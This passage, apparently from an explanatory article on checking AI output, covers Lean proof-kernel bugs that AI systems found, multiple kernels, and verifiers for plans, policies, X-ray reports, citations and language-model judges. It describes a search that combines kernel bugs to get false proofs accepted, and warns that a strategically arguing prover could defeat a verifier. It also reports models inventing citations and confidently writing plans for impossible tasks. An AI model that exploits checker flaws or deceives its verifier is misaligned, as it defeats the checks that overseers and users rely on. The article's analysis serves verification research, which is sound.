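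On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. De Moura's team fixed the fault one hour later, three days after Kumar's publication. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so nanoda's current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests instead that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

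The bug could be exploited even with Comparator, according to the notes that Lean (2026) issued with the fix. An author was unlikely to trigger it by accident, because it required special code that sent a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary interface, which would have caught the mistake. Some Lean users proposed restricting such code, but de Moura argues that this would not solve the problem, since an attacker can also write the proof files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms whatever their source.

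People soon found more faults, many with the help of AI. Lean (2026) had already fixed a separate kernel bug on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then used its own models to search for others. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside the kernel, in code that handles text, that let an obviously meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem receive Lean's usual blue check marks. The fault affected every stable version up to the one released in August. A fault that is repaired soon after it is reported may therefore have existed for a long time before that.

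De Moura attributes the Collatz bug to the program that implements Lean's logic, and these incidents don't mean that the logic itself is inconsistent. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate a closely related system into standard set theory with some additional axioms, and standard set theory into that kind of system. Mathematicians who trust set theory with those axioms therefore have good reason to trust Lean's logic, provided that the kernel follows it.

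After programmers fix a bug in a proof checker's kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel, and any proof that depended on the bug should now fail.

### How independent are separate kernels?

Using several kernels lowers the risk only if they have different faults. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and suggested that the backup checker might turn out to be faulty too.

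Evidence published over the next few weeks was more favourable to independent checkers. The table gives nanoda's results for faults in Lean's official kernel or the software underneath it, based on de Moura's postmortem and the August release notes from Lean (2026).

| Fault | Did nanoda avoid the error? |
|---|---|
| Uninspected part of a data type (Collatz) | Not in the older version, which had a separate bug |
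| Mistakes that OpenAI helped to find in late July | Yes, all of them |
| Stored comparisons that made results depend on their order | Yes, for both false proofs |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | No |
| Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | Yes |

In the case where nanoda failed, two separately written programs accepted the same false proof. A third kernel, lean4lean, showed the opposite pattern. It shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel, but Lean's developers believe it lacked the faulty test for propositions. Separate authors and programming languages therefore help, but they don't make failures independent.

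An attacker or a persistent AI system can also search for a proof that combines different bugs, as the Collatz example did. Two kernels that failed at random would rarely fail on the same proof, but a deliberate search could exploit both if each had a usable bug at the same time. If each kernel has such a bug 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a proof can always combine them, a search could get an invalid proof past two kernels 1% of the time and past five kernels 0.001% of the time. Shared designs or an outdated version of any kernel would raise those figures.

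Paulson proposes a smaller kernel instead. The Collatz bug arose in the Lean kernel's built-in rules for complicated data types, and Paulson attributes several bugs in another proof checker, Rocq, to built-in rules for recursive functions. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few basic principles and construct these features outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. This takes the system's developers far more work. De Moura responds that proof terms have their own advantage, since a kernel can recheck them separately from the untrusted software that produced them.

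Lean's developers have since added more kernels and begun to verify them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels and a single command that runs them all. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and also wrote a formal proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Trust in this kernel therefore rests on a formal proof rather than on the neural network that wrote it.

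The consistency proof still relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk of a compiler fault, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The Rust version uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same fault. But the two programs are not independent checks of the procedure, because they share it.

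Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. One newer project has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura warns that the current method of running additional kernels does not scale to developments of that size. Unless that changes, the largest AI-written proofs, which people are least able to read, will also be the hardest to check with more than one kernel.

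## Can a hard check be applied to ordinary text?

A proof checker can test a theorem because someone has written it in a formal language. Most of what language models write, such as a travel plan, an answer about a refund or a report on an X-ray, comes with no formal statement. Researchers have tried to supply one, with more success for some kinds of text than others.

### Plans and schedules

A plan lists actions that should lead from a given start to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot arm moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. A plan that starts by lifting B fails because A is on top of it. To check any plan, a program only has to track the blocks' positions, test whether each move is allowed, and compare the final position with the goal.

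*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, proposed a loop in which a language model suggests answers and external verifiers of this kind check them. After each rejection, the system sends the model a description of the error.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement with models including OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested it with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. Each model had up to ten attempts per problem.

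| Task | Model | Solved alone | Solved with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday itineraries with a budget | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Holiday itineraries with a budget | o1-preview | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Trips through several cities | GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | GPT-4o | 56.1% | 83.3% |
| Blocksworld, 20 or more moves | o1-preview | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | o1-preview | 12.7% | 43.6% |

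The verifiers also changed what happened when the model failed. GPT-4o alone failed on about 97% of the multi-city trips, usually without any sign that the plan was wrong. With the verifiers, the system returned an accepted plan for 40% of those trips and no plan for the rest.

Abstention matters most when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals. It identified 27 as impossible but wrote full plans for 54, all of which a verifier would reject.

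Another task was to meet as many friends as possible in a day, but the verifier described by Gundawar and colleagues checked only that each meeting was feasible. A plan to meet one friend would pass even if there was time to meet six.

Newer models can solve many more planning problems alone. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 new problems written in a formal planning language, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. But it failed on 115 of the original problems, and the researchers needed VAL, a plan verifier, to identify its valid plans.

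People usually make requests in ordinary language, which has to be translated into a formal problem before a program can check the plan. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had a language model write the formal problem and passed it to a conventional planning program. On four sets of problems from the PlanBench benchmark, GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7% and 49%, and the combined system solved between 90% and 100%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% both alone and in the combined system.

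The combined system did no better on everyday scheduling. GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% of multi-city trip problems alone and 3.3% with the planning program, a difference within the margin of error. These scores are also uncertain because another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the plans. If GPT-5.4 omits a traveller's request to be in Rome on Friday from the formal problem, a plan can be formally correct without meeting that request.

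### Company policies

A company's refund rules change rarely, so translating them into logic once can pay off over thousands of customer questions. Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. In advance, a language model translates the policy into logical rules, which a person can review.
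2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the translations. By default, the check continues only if all three agree.
4. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows, and the system approves the answer.

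A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the total. Visitors can also buy credits in batches of five, at 60 cents each. Each credit counts as a dollar toward up to half the charge, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough, and a chatbot answers no.

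The chatbot is right if the visitor uses no credits, because the visit then costs $35.75. But the solver found a case with credits in which the answer is wrong. With 25% off and the processing fee, the charge is $38.13. The visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the rest in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. An and colleagues asked two Claude models to judge the chatbot's answer, and both wrongly accepted it.

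Amazon says publicly that the service can "verify accuracy by up to 99%", according to All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026). Bayless and colleagues also report "soundness" above 99%, but they use the word to mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 100%.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers about policy documents, three times each. It approved correct answers in 169 of 1,131 tests and wrong answers in 10 of 558. The table compares the service with a panel of three language models that had to approve an answer unanimously, and with LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

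| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three matching translations | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Panel of three language models | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| LINC | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

By Bayes' rule, an approval from Amazon's checks multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 8, compared with about 6 for the panel. This is useful evidence but far from a guarantee. Two-thirds of the answers in the test were correct. If only a tenth had been, with the same approval rates, about half of the approvals would have been wrong, and the soundness score would still have been 98.4%.

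The system can approve a wrong answer even when the solver's logic is faultless, because language models translate both the policy and the answer and can mistranslate either. Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in this test. In a separate case study of an airline's refund policy, human review increased the number of correct answers approved from 11 of 44 to 20, and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two of 18 to none. With only 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate of wrong approvals after review could still be as high as about 15%.

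The review took several hours, partly because the policy was unclear and a solver cannot determine what the airline meant. The policy offered refunds for delays of at least five hours without stating whether passengers who had flown anyway could claim one. It also refused refunds to anyone who missed a flight that had operated. The exceptions, such as being denied boarding, came much later, and the automatic translation had treated the refusal as absolute.

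The system can also send its objections back to the chatbot for another attempt. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Because the check is not sound, retrying also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. On the earlier test documents, An and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions for 14 questions that the documents could not answer. The system eventually approved an answer to one of them, while the panel of language models approved answers to nine.

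### Diagnoses and findings

A radiology report usually has findings, which describe what the image shows, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that tests whether the impression follows from the findings in chest X-ray reports that models write from the images.

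A language model turns the report's findings into a list of yes-or-no statements and marks anything the report doesn't mention as absent. Another language model drafted the medical rules in advance, and clinicians corrected them. For each diagnosis, a solver called Z3 tests whether the diagnosis could be false while the findings and the rules are all true. For example, if the findings include a blunted costophrenic angle (the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm) and, under the rules, this means fluid around the lung, then that diagnosis can't be false and it passes.

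If the angle in the X-ray is perfectly sharp but the model reports blunting and diagnoses fluid, the report still passes, because the diagnosis follows from the reported findings. The verifier checks only the text, not the image. It would catch a report that described a healthy lung and then diagnosed fluid, but not one in which the findings and diagnosis were both invented and consistent with each other. Singh and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on correct findings, which a radiologist has to confirm.

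The verifier also rejects a correct diagnosis if the image does show fluid but the model did not mention the blunted angle.

Singh and colleagues compared the results with known diagnoses for two collections of X-rays. For all seven models, removing every diagnosis that failed the check increased the share of remaining diagnoses that were correct, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. It also removed some correct diagnoses, so the share of real conditions that the reports identified fell by 1 to 9 points.

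Translating the text into logic can also introduce errors. Experts found no mistakes in a sample of 100 translations, which is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Citations

A citation implies that its source exists and supports the sentence. A program can check whether the source exists by looking up its title and authors in a library database, and that alone would catch many fabrications. In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported finding about 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers that human reviewers had accepted for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

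In a 2025 experiment by Jake Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health and cited 176 sources, 35 of which did not exist. Another 64 citations were to real articles but contained errors, most often in the article's identification number. A database lookup that requires every detail to match would reject these real sources too, while a more lenient one might match an invented reference to a real article with a similar title.

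As with invented package names, a successful lookup shows only that something with that name exists. In 2025, a Stanford team including Kevin Wu and James Zou tested whether the sources language models cite for medical answers support those answers. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

A program can check direct quotations more strictly, by searching the source for the exact words. But a quotation can match the source and still misrepresent it. For example, the words "the drug reduces deaths" appear in an article that reports "no evidence that the drug reduces deaths". Checking a paraphrase requires reading both texts and judging whether they agree. The Stanford team used a language model for most of this work, because people could not have read tens of thousands of statements and sources.

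### Who writes the statement to be checked?

In most of these systems, a language model writes part of what the verifier checks, such as the planning problem, the premises or the list of findings. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for combining neural networks with symbolic verifiers, maintains that the guarantee still holds because a sound verifier still checks every output. This is true of the formal statement, as it is when a model writes the Lean version of a theorem, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors in translating the original text. If a model translates "refunds within 30 days" as "refunds after 30 days", the solver will approve the wrong claims.

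Yin's experiment shows how a good verifier can fail to help in this way. A language model split each mathematics problem into subproblems and solved them, a program checked the results, and the model combined them into a final answer. The program was correct on all 42 of its own test cases. Yet the whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model alone solved all 20 every time.

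The program had often checked the wrong thing. Sometimes the model wrote subproblems that did not match the original question, and the program correctly confirmed their answers. In other cases, the model changed a result while combining the parts, after the program had finished checking. A later check on final answers caught one such change, where the model had turned the range from 0 to 1 into −1 to 1.

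The experiment shows how such systems fail but not how often. It used one family of models and a single author's design. The model alone already had a perfect score, so verification could not have raised it.

One remedy is to prepare the verifier's input without a language model. Yin did this in a study of 20 fictional medical cases, using the Alvarado score, which doctors use to assess suspected appendicitis. Keyword rules found the score's eight inputs in the case notes, and if any were missing, the program calculated the range of possible scores. In one case, the range was 3 to 8, so the program did not support a model's confident diagnosis. In another, a blood count was missing, but every score in the range of 7 to 9 meant high risk, so the program flagged nothing. Keyword rules can misread unusual wording, but a person can inspect them.

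A verifier's settings are also part of the trusted base. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for filtering what chatbots receive and write. Turning on its fact-checking option without enabling the component that does the checking had no effect and produced no warning, so all 30 contradictory statements passed.

### Language models as verifiers

When no formal statement is available, a second language model can question the first. *Position* points out that soundness then becomes probabilistic. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) measured those probabilities for several pairs of models. One model, the *prover*, breaks its answer into three to five smaller claims. The other, the *verifier*, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

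The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
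| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The 84.2% in the first row overstates how much Haiku's check helped, because Sonnet was usually right anyway. The percentages imply that Haiku accepted 24 of the 46 wrong final answers, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.6. Asking Sonnet each question eight times and trusting only unanimous answers worked better. This covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, but it took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

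In the last row, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others, in line with Zhang and colleagues' simulations of the same pair. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku lacked the knowledge to challenge answers to the hardest questions, so it accepted those answers. The stronger pair had a similar problem in one subject. On 25 engineering questions, 31% of its accepted answers were right, compared with 56% of the rest.

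A user can't see this reversal without knowing the right answers. The tests also assume that the prover defends its honest best answer. Sedoc and colleagues warn that a prover arguing strategically could defeat the method.

Language models may also check whether they have enough information to answer a question without checking whether that information is valid. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small models arithmetic problems with an added claim that the problem did not support. One problem never mentioned a price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question began with the claim that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

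The four models objected to unsupported facts 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the facts could be used in a calculation. Accepting a premise in a question is often reasonable, and nobody had told the models to reject unsupported ones. But if a fabricated premise comes from a faulty document search or another model, accepting it carries the fabrication into the answer.

Madiraju then had the models judge worked solutions. The judges approved 78% to 99% of solutions that lacked a necessary step. This could be defensible when the gap was obvious, because they had to decide whether the answer followed. Approving an invented supporting fact is harder to defend, yet the largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, rejected only 29% of the solutions that contained one. The judge with the lowest rejection rate did almost no checking, returning "valid" for 148 of 150 solutions.

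These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. Madiraju also told one model to decide, before replying, whether to answer, ask for more information or reject the question. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.
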